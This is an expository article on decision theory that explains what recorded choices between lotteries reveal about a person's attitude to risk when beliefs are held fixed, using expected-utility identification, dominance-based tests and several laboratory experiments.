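# What choices reveal about risk attitudes when beliefs are held fixed

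## Beliefs, utility functions and the meaning of identification

Economists and decision theorists usually explain a choice under uncertainty by how likely the person thinks each outcome is and how much each outcome is worth to them. Researchers who study revealed preference start from recorded choices and infer which beliefs and valuations could have produced them. Suppose the only recorded choice is that a person turned down a certain 40 for a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays 50 on average, so the person might enjoy risk, not care about it, or dislike it but not enough to pass up an extra 10 on average. An observer needs a few definitions to say how far one choice can settle which of these is true.

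### Expected utility

A lottery is a list of money outcomes with known probabilities. The coin toss is one, and so is a sure 40, which has a single outcome. Often the probabilities are not given. Betting on a horse or leaving a house uninsured is an act, meaning an option whose payoff depends on which state of the world turns out to be true. The decision maker's belief is the set of probabilities they assign to those states, and given a belief, every act can be treated as a lottery. In an example from Bonanno (2015), a cyclist is deciding whether to insure her bicycle against theft. She can use the local theft rate as her probability, or a lower figure because she knows that she, unlike other people, always locks her bicycle.

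The oldest rule for ranking lotteries is to compare their average payoffs. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces the problem with this rule to a game that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 dollar if that takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people weigh the utility of money rather than the amount, and that each further gain adds less utility than the one before. For someone with 50,000 dollars and a logarithmic utility function, the game is worth about 9 dollars.

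Expected utility theory evaluates lotteries using a utility function u, which assigns a number to each sum of money, with larger sums getting larger numbers. A lottery's expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The handbook entry *Decision Theory* presents the rule as an instruction to prefer acts with higher expected utility. In the study of revealed preference, the rule is used as a description. The observer models people as if they maximized expected utility and asks which u would fit their choices.

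The shape of u represents a person's attitude to risk. The person is risk-averse if u is concave (its graph flattens as money increases), risk-neutral if u is linear, and risk-seeking if u is convex (its graph steepens). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* uses Jensen's inequality to show that u is concave exactly when the person likes the average payoff of every lottery at least as much as the lottery itself. The same notes define the certainty equivalent as the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. It is never above the average payoff for a risk-averse person and never below it for a risk-seeking one. Here is the coin toss under four utility functions.

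| Utility function | Shape | Utility of a sure 40 | Expected utility of the toss | Certainty equivalent of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | concave | 6.3 | 5 | 25 |
| x^0.9 | slightly concave | 27.7 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| x | linear | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| x² | convex | 1,600 | 5,000 | 70.7 |

A person with the square-root function would have kept the 40. The other three take the toss, and one of them is risk-averse.

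A utility function need not be concave, linear or convex throughout. Machina recalls that Friedman and Savage, in 1948, used a function that is concave at low wealth and convex at high wealth to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A linear function meets the textbook definitions of both concave and convex, so one has to say "strictly concave" or "strictly convex" where the difference matters.

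### What a complete ranking would settle

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a utility function can represent a person's preferences. The person must be able to rank all lotteries consistently. The ranking must be continuous, which means that any middling outcome is exactly as good as some mixture of the best and the worst. It must also satisfy the independence axiom, which requires that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third lottery. Machina explains this axiom with a coin flip. If tails brings the same prize whatever the person picks, the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so the person should pick as they would have without the coin.

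Under those conditions a utility function exists, and it is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the current form of the result, restated in *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025), two functions u and v represent the same preference exactly when v = αu + β, with α positive.

Once the utilities of two sums are fixed, the person's choices determine the rest. Suppose u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and we ask the person what probability p of winning 100, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure 40. The expected utility of that lottery is p, so if the answer is 0.55, u(40) must be 0.55. Asking the same question about every other sum between 0 and 100 gives the whole curve over that range.

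So a complete ranking of lotteries fixes the attitude to risk completely, but it contains a lot of information. Bonanno shows that with m possible outcomes, an observer needs to ask at most m − 1 questions. One puts the outcomes in order, and the rest find an indifference probability for each outcome between the worst and the best. For sums from 0 to 100 in steps of one cent, the observer needs 9,999 exact indifference probabilities. Machina describes the fractile method, which uses certainty equivalents instead. The observer asks for the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between 0 and 100, then for the certainty equivalents of an even chance between that answer and 0 and an even chance between that answer and 100. A person with the square-root utility function would answer 25, 6.25 and 56.25, which have utilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each round halves the gaps in utility between the known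 points, but the method recovers the whole function only in the limit.

Real choice data are more limited than this because they are finite and seldom record indifference. Indifference between two options gives an equation, whereas accepting the toss gives only an inequality, here u(40) ≤ 1/2, which many utility curves satisfy. Curello and colleagues remark that an observer can recover a preference from choice data, provided the data are "sufficiently rich". The difficulty is determining how rich the data must be and what to conclude when they fall short.

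### Measuring and comparing risk aversion

Concavity is a yes-or-no property, but for most purposes economists want a number. The second derivative u″ measures how sharply the curve bends, but it changes when u is multiplied by a positive constant, which should not affect the measure. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt therefore divided it by the slope. Absolute risk aversion is A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), and relative risk aversion multiplies this by wealth, giving R(x) = −x u″(x)/u′(x). At every x, R is 1/2 for the square-root function, 0.1 for x^0.9, 0 for a linear function, −1 for x², and 1 for the logarithm.

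Absolute risk aversion governs how a person treats gains and losses of fixed size, and relative risk aversion how they treat gains and losses in proportion to wealth. The observer therefore also has to know the person's wealth. The table above treats the prize as all the money the person has. Give someone with the square-root function another 1,000, and their certainty equivalent for the toss rises from 25 to about 49.4, so they too choose the toss over a sure 40, even though their u hasn't changed. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that functions with constant absolute risk aversion are convenient in applied work because wealth drops out of the calculation. Functions with constant relative risk aversion need a figure for wealth, which researchers often don't observe, so they assume one or use a stand-in such as the value of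 the person's home.

Menahem Yaari's definition of "more risk-averse", which Curello and colleagues adopt, uses only behaviour. Person 1 is more risk-averse than person 2 if she takes a sure thing over a lottery whenever person 2 does. Pratt's theorem ties this definition to the utility functions, and the MIT notes prove the main equivalences. Person 1 is more risk-averse exactly when u₁ = g(u₂) for some increasing concave g. Equivalently, her certainty equivalent is no higher than person 2's for every lottery, or her absolute risk aversion satisfies A₁ ≥ A₂ at every level of wealth. Differentiating u₁ = g(u₂) connects the first condition to the last, because it gives A₁ = A₂ − (g″/g′)u₂′, and the extra term raises A₁ wherever g is concave. For example, a person with utility √x is more risk-averse than one with utility x^0.9, since √x is x^0.9 raised to the power 5/9. Many pairs of people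 can't be ranked, because one may be more cautious at low wealth and the other at high wealth.

### Which functions fit

Here, a dataset is a finite list of menus, each with the option the person chose from it. A utility function rationalizes the dataset if every choice maximizes the function's expected value on its menu. Echenique (2019) sets up the test similarly in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*. The theorist first specifies a class of utility functions, and the data are consistent with the theory if at least one function in the class rationalizes them.

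The data are consistent if at least one utility function rationalizes them under the stated assumptions. Identification concerns which functions do so, and the identified set contains all of them. If the set contains only one function, up to the choice of zero and unit, the utility function is point identified.

The identified set depends on the stated assumptions as well as the data. Suppose the person had said that a sure 40 was exactly as good as the coin toss. That tells us only that u(40) = 1/2, so the identified set contains every increasing curve that passes through that point, starts from u(0) = 0 and ends at u(100) = 1. If we also assume that u is a power of x, only one power fits, roughly x^0.757, with relative risk aversion of about 0.24. The assumption has reduced the set to a single function without any new data. Barseghyan and colleagues show the same effect with insurance choices.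 If one number describes the curvature of u and everybody shares it, records of households choosing between one policy and no policy can be enough to identify that number, provided that prices vary sufficiently. They call the assumption "a strong restriction", and most of the literature they survey makes it.

### Why beliefs come first

The discussion so far has treated the probabilities as known. That is reasonable for a coin toss but often not for insurance, where people can make the same purchase because they fear risk or because they overestimate the danger.

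An example from Barseghyan and colleagues shows how badly beliefs and risk attitudes can be confused. The same willingness to pay for insurance can imply risk aversion, risk neutrality or risk seeking, depending only on what the household believes about the chance of loss. Suppose a household faces a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000, so that full cover at a fair price would cost 500, and the household will pay at most 1,000. If it believes the chance of loss is 5 percent, it must be risk-averse, with a coefficient of about 0.00014 under constant absolute risk aversion. If it believes the chance is 10 percent, 1,000 equals the average loss it expects, so it is risk-neutral. If it believes the chance is 15 percent, it expects an average loss of 1,500, so it must be risk-seeking, with a coefficient of about −0.0001.

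Predictions are also weaker when the observer doesn't know a person's belief. Suppose the observer sees a risk-averse person prefer a safe act to a risky one at various levels of wealth. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) shows that the person may still accept a risky act with slightly better payoffs, because they may be close to risk-neutral and hold a belief that made them nearly indifferent between the first two acts.

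Experimenters avoid the problem by using a randomizing device with known odds. Echenique calls this case "risk" and uses "uncertainty" when the observer also has to infer the probabilities. Fixing a person's belief means treating it as given, as in the experiments, whether or not it is accurate. It is a further assumption that the person held the same belief each time they chose, since a household may think differently about floods after one has reached its street.

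### Three meanings of "uninformative"

With the belief fixed, anything in the choices that the observer can't explain by probabilities has to come from the utility function u. The choices may still leave some ambiguity about the attitude to risk, and calling them "uninformative" about it can mean three quite different things.

Identification fails completely when every increasing utility function u fits a person's choices. If a person chooses a coin flip that pays 100 or 40 over one that pays 100 or 0, any increasing u rationalizes the choice, because the first lottery pays at least as much on either side of the coin and more on one. Theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Choices of this kind contain no information about the shape of u, however many we observe.

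A weaker claim is that utility functions for all three risk attitudes fit the choice. For example, choosing the coin toss over a sure 40 rules out some functions, including the square root if the person has no other money. But x^0.9, x and x² all fit, so the observer has learned something about u and still can't tell whether the person is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

The weakest claim is that the degree of risk aversion isn't pinned down. Suppose the person had turned down the toss for a sure 45. Then u(45) ≥ 1/2, while a linear function gives 0.45 and a convex one gives no more than that, so the person is neither risk-neutral nor risk-seeking. How risk-averse they are is wide open: among functions of the form x^(1−R), every R from about 0.13 up to 1 fits. (Strictly, the choice doesn't even prove that u is concave throughout. A curve that rises steeply to 45 and bends upward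 somewhere after that would fit as well.)

If every utility function fits the choices, then risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking all fit them, and if all three attitudes fit, the choices don't determine the degree of risk aversion. Neither inference works in reverse, so evidence that the degree is undetermined, which is easy to find, is not evidence that every utility function fits.

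## What a finite list of choices between lotteries can rule out

Expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, so an observer can work out exactly which utility functions are consistent with a list of choices between lotteries.

### One choice, one inequality

Write down every sum of money that appears in any of the lotteries, in increasing order, as x₁ to xₙ. The unknowns are the n numbers u(x₁) to u(xₙ). If the person chooses a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ over one with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, then

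(p₁ − q₁)u(x₁) + (p₂ − q₂)u(x₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)u(xₙ) ≥ 0.

The observer knows all the coefficients, so this is one linear inequality in n unknowns. The utility functions u that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Functions on the boundary make the person indifferent between the two lotteries. Each further choice cuts the space again, and so does each requirement that a larger sum have a higher utility. A choice from a menu of three lotteries makes two cuts, one for each lottery the person turned down. The identified set is what remains after all the cuts.

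Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, point out that a computer can easily check whether such a system has a solution. A single choice from a budget is harder to check because it compares the chosen option with infinitely many others. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) applies the same idea to whole rankings. It uses a linear program to test whether some list of utilities produces a given ranking of the lotteries in an experiment, and repeats this for every possible ranking. A ranking is compatible with expected utility exactly when such a list exists.

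The set of utility functions that fit the data is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so if two functions fit, every weighted average of them fits too. The data constrain u only at the n sums, and between those sums u can follow any increasing path. A concave function therefore fits if and only if some n values that satisfy the inequalities form a concave curve when joined by straight lines. The same test applies to convex functions, with a convex curve instead.

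### A cautious choice and a bold one

Take someone who chooses the coin toss between 100 and 0 over a sure 40, and who also chooses a sure 60 over the toss. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 1/2, and the two choices require

u(40) ≤ 1/2 ≤ u(60).

For a power function x^a, rescaled to equal 1 at 100, the condition becomes 0.4^a ≤ 1/2 ≤ 0.6^a. The left inequality holds when a is at least ln 2 / ln 2.5, about 0.76, and the right one when a is at most ln 2 / ln(5/3), about 1.36. The powers that satisfy both include concave, linear and convex functions, with relative risk aversion from 0.24 down to −0.36. The square root still violates the condition at the sure 40, and x² now violates it at the sure 60, which it gives a utility of only 0.36.

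Before the choices, the pair (u(40), u(60)) could lie anywhere in the triangle where 0 < u(40) < u(60) < 1. The choices confine it to a square with half the triangle's area. Concave functions fill one-sixtieth of that square and convex functions another sixtieth, and the two regions touch only at (0.4, 0.6), which represents risk neutrality. Everywhere else in the square, u is concave in some places and convex in others. For instance, someone who sees little difference between 0 and 40, or between 60 and 100, might have u(40) = 0.1 and u(60) = 0.9, and would make the same two choices. Areas aren't probabilities, and most economists would consider a mildly curved function more plausible than that one, but the two choices don't favor either.

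### Why higher means leave all three attitudes open

In both choices, the person took the option with the higher average payoff (50 rather than 40, then 60 rather than 50). If every choice in a finite dataset follows this pattern, the data are consistent with risk aversion, risk neutrality or risk seeking.

To prove this, suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and M, and every chosen lottery has a strictly higher mean than each lottery the person rejected. Let d be the smallest of these differences in means, and let u(x) = x − εx², with ε > 0. A lottery's expected utility is then its mean minus ε times its average squared payoff. Average squared payoffs differ by at most M² between two lotteries, so the chosen lottery has the higher expected utility as long as ε < d/M². The function is increasing up to M as long as ε < 1/(2M). Any ε below both bounds therefore gives a strictly concave function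 that rationalizes the data. The same ε works for x + εx², which is strictly convex, and u(x) = x fits by assumption.

Geometrically, the straight line lies strictly inside every half-space, so a small enough step in any direction stays inside.

The step can be fairly large. In the example, the average squared payoff is 1,600 for the sure 40, 5,000 for the toss and 3,600 for the sure 60. The function x − εx² fits the choices for any ε up to 10/3,400, and at that limit an extra unit of money at 100 is worth about two-fifths of what it is worth at 0. The convex function x + εx² fits for any ε up to 10/1,400, and at that limit the extra unit is worth about 2.4 times as much at 100 as at 0.

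The amount of curvature the data allow depends on how far apart the means are. Suppose the person had chosen the toss over a sure 49.9, and a sure 50.1 over the toss. All three attitudes would still fit, but in the power family only powers between about 0.997 and 1.003 would be possible. Within that family the person is very nearly risk-neutral, so reporting only that all three attitudes fit would leave out most of what the choices reveal.

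### A choice that excludes only risk neutrality

Someone who chooses the lottery with the lower mean can't be risk-neutral, but that choice isn't always enough to tell whether they are risk-averse or risk-seeking.

Suppose lottery A pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, and lottery B pays nothing with probability 0.1 and 50 with probability 0.9. A pays 19 on average and B pays 45, so a person who picks A gives up 26 on average. A cautious person might still pick A because it always pays at least 10, while B can pay nothing, and a bold person might pick it because only A can pay 100.

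With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the choice of A requires

u(50) − u(10) ≤ 1/9.

So moving from 10 to 50 must bring at most a ninth of the utility gained in moving from 0 to 100. The straight line fails this condition by a wide margin, because it puts 0.4 of the gain there. A concave function can satisfy it by putting nearly all the gain below 10. For example, min(x, 10), which rises to 10 and then stays flat, gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 9. A convex function can instead put nearly all the gain above 50. For example, max(x − 50, 0) gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 0. Both functions are flat in places, and utility functions here have to increase everywhere, but adding 0.01x to each makes it increase everywhere without reversing either comparison.

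The powers x^a that fit are those with a below about 0.08 or above about 3.16. A researcher who considered only risk-averse powers would conclude that relative risk aversion is at least 0.92 and miss the convex ones. The identified set can be convex despite the gap between the two ranges because the average of a concave power and a convex power is not itself a power. That average rises steeply, flattens, and then steepens again, and a person with that utility function would also choose A.

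### Exact tests

To show that a hypothesis is consistent with the choices, an observer needs to find only one function that fits them. Rejecting the hypothesis is harder, because the observer has to rule out infinitely many functions. The observer can do this with a theorem of the alternative, which states that either a system of linear inequalities has a solution, or one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction.

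Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, works through the case of one choice, of p over a different lottery q. Suppose no increasing u makes p strictly better. Then there must be non-negative multipliers y₁, y₂, … on the requirements u(x₂) > u(x₁), u(x₃) > u(x₂) and so on, such that these requirements and the choice inequality cancel out. Reading the sum one payoff at a time, from the lowest, gives

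p₁ − q₁ = y₁ ≥ 0,
(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂) = y₂ ≥ 0,

and so on up the list. So for every k, p puts at least as much probability on the k lowest payoffs as q does. That is exactly what it means for q to first-order dominate p. As long as the person hasn't chosen a dominated lottery, some increasing utility function explains the choice.

With several choices, each choice inequality has its own multiplier. Rescaled to add up to 1, these multipliers become probability weights. Mixing the chosen lotteries with these weights gives a lottery P, and mixing the rejected ones with the same weights gives Q. The data are inconsistent with every increasing u exactly when Q first-order dominates P for some set of weights.

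Suppose someone chooses a sure 40 over the coin toss, and a 20 percent chance of 100 over a 45 percent chance of 40. Neither rejected lottery dominates the one chosen over it, but no increasing function u fits both choices. The first choice requires u(40) ≥ 0.5, while the second requires 0.2 ≥ 0.45u(40), so u(40) can't exceed about 0.44. If the first pair gets a weight of 2/7 and the second 5/7, the mixture of rejected lotteries dominates the mixture of chosen ones. Both mixtures pay 100 with probability 1/7, but the rejected one pays 40 with probability 0.32 and the chosen one with probability 0.29.

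Peter Fishburn had applied separation arguments of this kind to expected utility in the 1970s, in *Separation theorems and expected utilities*. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, gave the result a natural interpretation, that a choice function either fits expected utility or is "ex ante dominated for some prior". The prior assigns a probability to each menu. Before the menu is drawn, a person's plan for choosing from each one amounts to a single large lottery. If the plan doesn't fit expected utility, then for some prior a different plan would have given the person a lottery that dominates this one.

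The tests for concave and convex functions work the same way, with extra inequalities for the slopes of u. Concavity requires that the slope never rise from one interval to the next. In the sum, each of these requirements corresponds to moving probability from two outer payoffs to one between them without changing the mean. To state the results, let a lottery's shortfall below a threshold be the average amount by which its payoff falls below the threshold, and its excess over a threshold the average amount by which its payoff exceeds it.

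| Kind of utility function | No function of this kind fits exactly when, for some weights, |
|---|---|
| Increasing | Q first-order dominates P |
| Increasing and concave | Q has no larger shortfall than P below any threshold, and a higher mean |
| Increasing and strictly concave | Q has no larger shortfall than P below any threshold, and differs from P |
| Linear | Q has a higher mean |
| Increasing and convex | Q has no smaller excess than P over any threshold, and a higher mean |
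| Increasing and strictly convex | Q has no smaller excess than P over any threshold, and differs from P |

For two different lotteries, the shortfall condition is second-order stochastic dominance. This condition alone doesn't rule out every concave function, because a linear function counts as concave. If Q dominates P but has the same mean, a person with a linear function is indifferent and could have chosen either. Choosing P rules out the linear function only if Q also has a higher mean.

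The results in the table also depend on the observer taking a choice to show only that the chosen lottery is at least as good as the other. Suppose a person picks p over q on Monday and q over p on Tuesday. With equal weights on the two choices, P and Q are identical, and the choices fit any increasing function that makes the person indifferent between p and q. If the observer instead treats each choice as a strict preference, no function fits, so the test for increasing functions must count an exact tie between P and Q as a failure.

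The tests can also reject all three risk attitudes at once without rejecting expected utility. Suppose a person chooses a 30 percent chance of 100 over a sure 25, and a sure 50 over a 65 percent chance of 100. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the first choice requires u(25) ≤ 0.3 and the second requires u(50) ≥ 0.65. Neither choice alone excludes risk aversion, since a straight line fits the first and a square root fits the second. The two together exclude it, because a concave function has u(25) at least half as large as u(50), which is at least 0.325. The second choice alone rules out linear and convex functions, since they have u(50) ≤ 0.5. An increasing function with u(25) = 0.3 and u(50) = 0.65 still fits both choices, and it is steepest between 25 and 50.

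### Which choices are informative

For a single pair of lotteries, no weights are needed, and the table can help in designing questions. If the chosen lottery has the higher mean but doesn't dominate the other, the choice may exclude very risk-averse or very risk-seeking utility functions, as in the first example, but it can't exclude any of the three attitudes entirely.

A choice between lotteries with equal means is a sharper test of risk attitudes. A mean-preserving spread of a lottery moves probability from some payoff to payoffs on either side of it, leaving the mean unchanged. The coin toss is such a spread of a sure 50. Refusing the toss implies that u(50) ≥ 1/2, which excludes every strictly convex utility function, while taking it implies that u(50) ≤ 1/2, which excludes every strictly concave one. A linear utility function is consistent with either choice.

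To rule out risk neutrality as well, the person has to accept a lower mean, as when they turn down the toss for a sure 45. Taking the toss over a sure 55 also means accepting a lower mean, but it rules out linear and concave functions. These choices are so informative because the dominance conditions hold too. The sure 45 has a lower mean than the toss and less risk, so only a dislike of risk can explain choosing it. Lottery A, in the earlier example, also had a lower mean than B, but its worst and best outcomes were both better, so choosing it ruled out risk neutrality but neither of the other two risk attitudes.

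One spread tests the shape of u around one payoff. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) shows that an observer needs K − 2 spreads to test whether u is concave across K payoffs. The test starts from a lottery that puts some probability on every payoff except possibly the lowest and highest. For each payoff in between, one spread moves all of its probability to its two neighbours. A person's utility function is concave across the K payoffs exactly when they prefer the original lottery to each of these spreads. The original probabilities don't affect this result, because the amount of probability moved multiplies both sides of the expected-utility inequality and cancels.

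### What people choose

Goeree and García-Pola ran this test on 72 people, with payoffs of 1, 16, 21 and 38.5 dollars. For each of six baseline lotteries, each person made two choices, one between the baseline and a spread of the 16 and the other between the baseline and a spread of the 21. If utility u is scaled so that u(1) = 0 and u(38.5) = 1, refusing the spread of the 16 means u(16) ≥ ¾u(21), and refusing the spread of the 21 means u(21) ≥ 7/9 u(16) + 2/9. A concave utility function predicts refusing both spreads, and a convex one predicts accepting both. Someone who accepts one and refuses the other has a utility function that is concave over some payoffs and convex over others.

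| Spread of the 16 | Spread of the 21 | Shape of u | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | concave | 29.6% |
| Accepted | Accepted | convex | 14.8% |
| Accepted | Refused | steepest in the middle | 19.2% |
| Refused | Accepted | flattest in the middle | 36.3% |

Expected utility predicts that a person will give the same pair of answers for all six baselines. Only two of the 72 people did, and only one of them was risk-averse. Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the evidence gives little support to expected utility or concavity. They also find that most of the same people look risk-averse on a standard price list, which they attribute to the assumption that u is a power function.

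The failure of exact consistency is weaker evidence against expected utility than it sounds. A risk-neutral person is indifferent in all twelve choices, so they could answer at random and fail the test while still maximizing expected utility. People who are risk averse or risk seeking also lose little by choosing wrongly. For someone with a square-root utility function, the baseline that pays 16, 21 or 38.5 dollars with probabilities 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21 is worth about 23.30 dollars for certain, and choosing one of its spreads by mistake would cost them about 50 cents. The shares are also not very far from the 25 percent each that pure guessing would produce, although a statistical test rejects guessing. The experiment does show that most people's choices between lotteries with equal means do not consistently fit a concave utility function, as they should if strong risk aversion were nearly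 universal.

Near-indifference is easier to study when people face the same menu repeatedly. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus, five times each, without feedback. People could postpone a choice for a small fee. If someone picked different lotteries from the same menu on different occasions, the researchers counted each as chosen and tested whether indifference could explain the pattern.

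Dohmen and Gerasimou also introduced an axiom called Stable Attitudes to Risk. It applies to two pairs of lotteries whose payoff ranges overlap, where one lottery in each pair second-order dominates the other. A person who picks the dominant lottery from one pair must also pick it from the second. Expected utility doesn't imply this axiom in general, although Dohmen and Gerasimou present it as if it does. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is steepest in the middle violates the axiom by accepting one of the spreads in the four-payoff experiment above and refusing the other.

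The axiom is nevertheless a valid test in their experiment, thanks to the lotteries they used. Three of them pay 0, 10 or 20 and average 12. They put probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on the 10 and divide the difference equally between 0 and 20. Whichever two of the three a person compares, the choice comes down to the same inequality,

u(10) ≥ ½[u(0) + u(20)],

so anyone who maximizes expected utility has to answer all three comparisons alike. In single rounds of 15 decisions, 36 percent of people violated the axiom in the first round and 26 percent in the last. The share who fitted expected utility with strict preferences rose from 24 to 40 percent over the same period, which suggests that some of the inconsistency in one-off experiments is unfamiliarity with the task.

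Across all 75 decisions, 53 people (17 percent) made choices consistent with expected utility, 21 of them only because the researchers allowed for indifference. Of the 53, 52 were classified as risk-averse and one as risk-neutral. This is limited evidence for risk aversion, because the classification depends on a single inequality about the utility of 10. Another lottery in the experiment pays 0, 9 or 24 with probabilities 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. Dohmen and Gerasimou treat it as unranked against the other three, but it is a mean-preserving spread of each of them, so someone with a concave utility function would never strictly prefer it. Their classification doesn't use those comparisons, so some of the 52 could have a utility function that is concave around 10 but convex above 20. The 53 are also a selected group, because people who strongly dislike risk find the comparisons easier, and so answer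 more consistently, than people who are close to risk-neutral. The share of risk-averse people among the 53 may therefore be well above the share among all 308.

In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) tested, without assuming expected utility, whether any complete and transitive ranking could explain a person's choices while always placing a stochastically dominant lottery above the one it dominates. They reanalysed an experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues in which 103 people each faced 37 pairs of lotteries. For each pair, people could choose either lottery or one of three mixtures of the two.

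| Choices the researchers may discard per person | People who fit first-order dominance | People who fit second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 103 | 46 |
| 2 | 103 | 72 |
| 3 | 103 | 82 |
| 4 | 103 | 92 |

Almost everyone behaved as if more money was better, but only a fifth also behaved as if less risk was always better. The top row gives an upper limit on how many people could have a strictly concave utility function. Every such function respects second-order dominance, so none fits the exact choices of the other 83 people. Expected utility also implies that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two, and adding that requirement leaves 19 people who might have a strictly concave function.

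But those 83 people need not like risk. The second-order test requires a strict preference for the safer lottery, so a risk-neutral person who picked a mean-preserving spread would fail it, as would a risk-averse person who made one mistake in 37 choices. When the researchers could discard four choices per person, about a tenth of the total, 92 of the 103 people passed. The 100 people whose choices fitted first-order dominance need not all be expected-utility maximizers either, because many rankings that respect dominance cannot be represented by the expected value of a utility function u.

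An older experiment used a more forgiving standard from the start. Bruner (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, first identified risk-averse people with a separate task, then had them choose between lotteries with equal means, one of which second-order dominated the other. He counted how many people picked the dominant lottery at least seven times out of ten. About 76 percent of the risk-averse group did so, as did 96 percent of those the first task had classed as very risk-averse. One would expect this difference if people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake for them, because the riskier lottery is a worse choice for someone who dislikes risk more.

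## Known beliefs, varied beliefs and unknown beliefs

Participants in these experiments knew the odds of every lottery. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose between acts. An observer trying to learn their utility function u may know their belief, be able to change it, or not know it at all. Even a single bet gives very different information in each case.

### The switching belief

A person can do nothing, or take a bet that gains α in state 1 and loses β in state 0. Amounts here are changes from current wealth, so doing nothing pays 0. If the person assigns probability μ to state 1, refusing the bet is optimal when

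u(0) ≥ μu(α) + (1 − μ)u(−β).

Solving for μ shows that the person refuses when μ is below

μ* = (u(0) − u(−β)) / (u(α) − u(−β))

and takes the bet when μ is above it. At μ* they are indifferent.

A risk-neutral person's switching belief μ* is β/(α + β), which is 0.5 when α and β are both 10. A risk-averse person's is at least that high, and a risk-seeking person's is no higher. With u(−β) = 0 and u(α) = 1, μ* equals u(0), so it gives one point on the utility curve, just as an indifference probability does.

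A single choice at a known belief shows which side of that belief μ* is on. Someone who refuses to stake 10 against 10 on a fair coin has a μ* of at least 0.5. This rules out every strictly convex u, as refusing any mean-preserving spread would. Offering the same bet on the same coin again only checks for mistakes. To learn more with a coin, the observer has to change the stakes. For example, if the person becomes indifferent when the prize rises to 15, u(0) must lie halfway between u(−10) and u(15).

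An experimenter who controls the odds can vary the belief while keeping the stakes fixed, for example by repainting part of a wheel of fortune. Suppose the person starts taking the bet of 10 against 10 when the chance of winning reaches 0.6, rather than 0.5. Then u(0) = 0.6, so losing 10 lowers their utility one and a half times as much as winning 10 raises it. No linear or convex utility function fits this choice. If we assume constant absolute risk aversion A, the chance at which they switch is μ* = 1/(1 + e^(−10A)), and A is about 0.041. Finding the chance at which they would give up other sure sums for the bet would fill in the rest of the curve.

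Experimenters can test only a limited number of probabilities, so their choice of which to test matters. A person who refuses a bet at 0.5 and accepts it at 0.6 might still be risk-neutral, because a risk-neutral person is indifferent at 0.5 and could refuse. Refusing at 0.55 and accepting at 0.65 rules out risk neutrality and, under constant absolute risk aversion, implies a coefficient A between 0.020 and 0.062.

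The switching belief rises with risk aversion here because doing nothing pays a sum between the bet's two payoffs. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) prove the general condition in *Playing It Safe*. When there are two states and neither act dominates the other, greater risk aversion always widens the range of beliefs at which a person prefers act a to act b if and only if both of a's payoffs lie within the range of b's.

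When neither act's payoffs lie within the other's range, a high switching belief can reflect either risk aversion or risk seeking. Suppose act A pays 10 in state 1 and 100 in state 0, while act B pays 50 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. A risk-neutral person switches from A to B when the probability of state 1 reaches 0.71. A risk-averse person with utility x^0.1 switches at 0.88, and a risk-seeking person with utility x² switches at 0.81. When the probability of state 1 is 0.9, these acts are the lotteries A and B from the earlier example.

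### Choices that some belief would justify

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the person's belief. For every increasing u, μ* is strictly between 0 and 1, so the person will refuse the bet if they are pessimistic enough and take it if they are optimistic enough. The observer therefore can't infer anything about u from a single choice about this bet.

A choice from a larger menu can reveal more. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three acts, which we can think of as bets on the weather. One pays 1 if it rains, another pays 1 if it stays dry, and the third pays 1/3 either way. A risk-neutral person never picks the sure 1/3, because under any belief about the weather, at least one of the other bets has an expected payoff of 1/2 or more. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, some belief justifies the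 sure payment only if u(1/3) ≥ 1/2. Among power functions, this means relative risk aversion of at least 0.37. An observer who sees someone take the sure payment can therefore rule out risk neutrality and risk seeking without knowing how likely that person thinks rain is.

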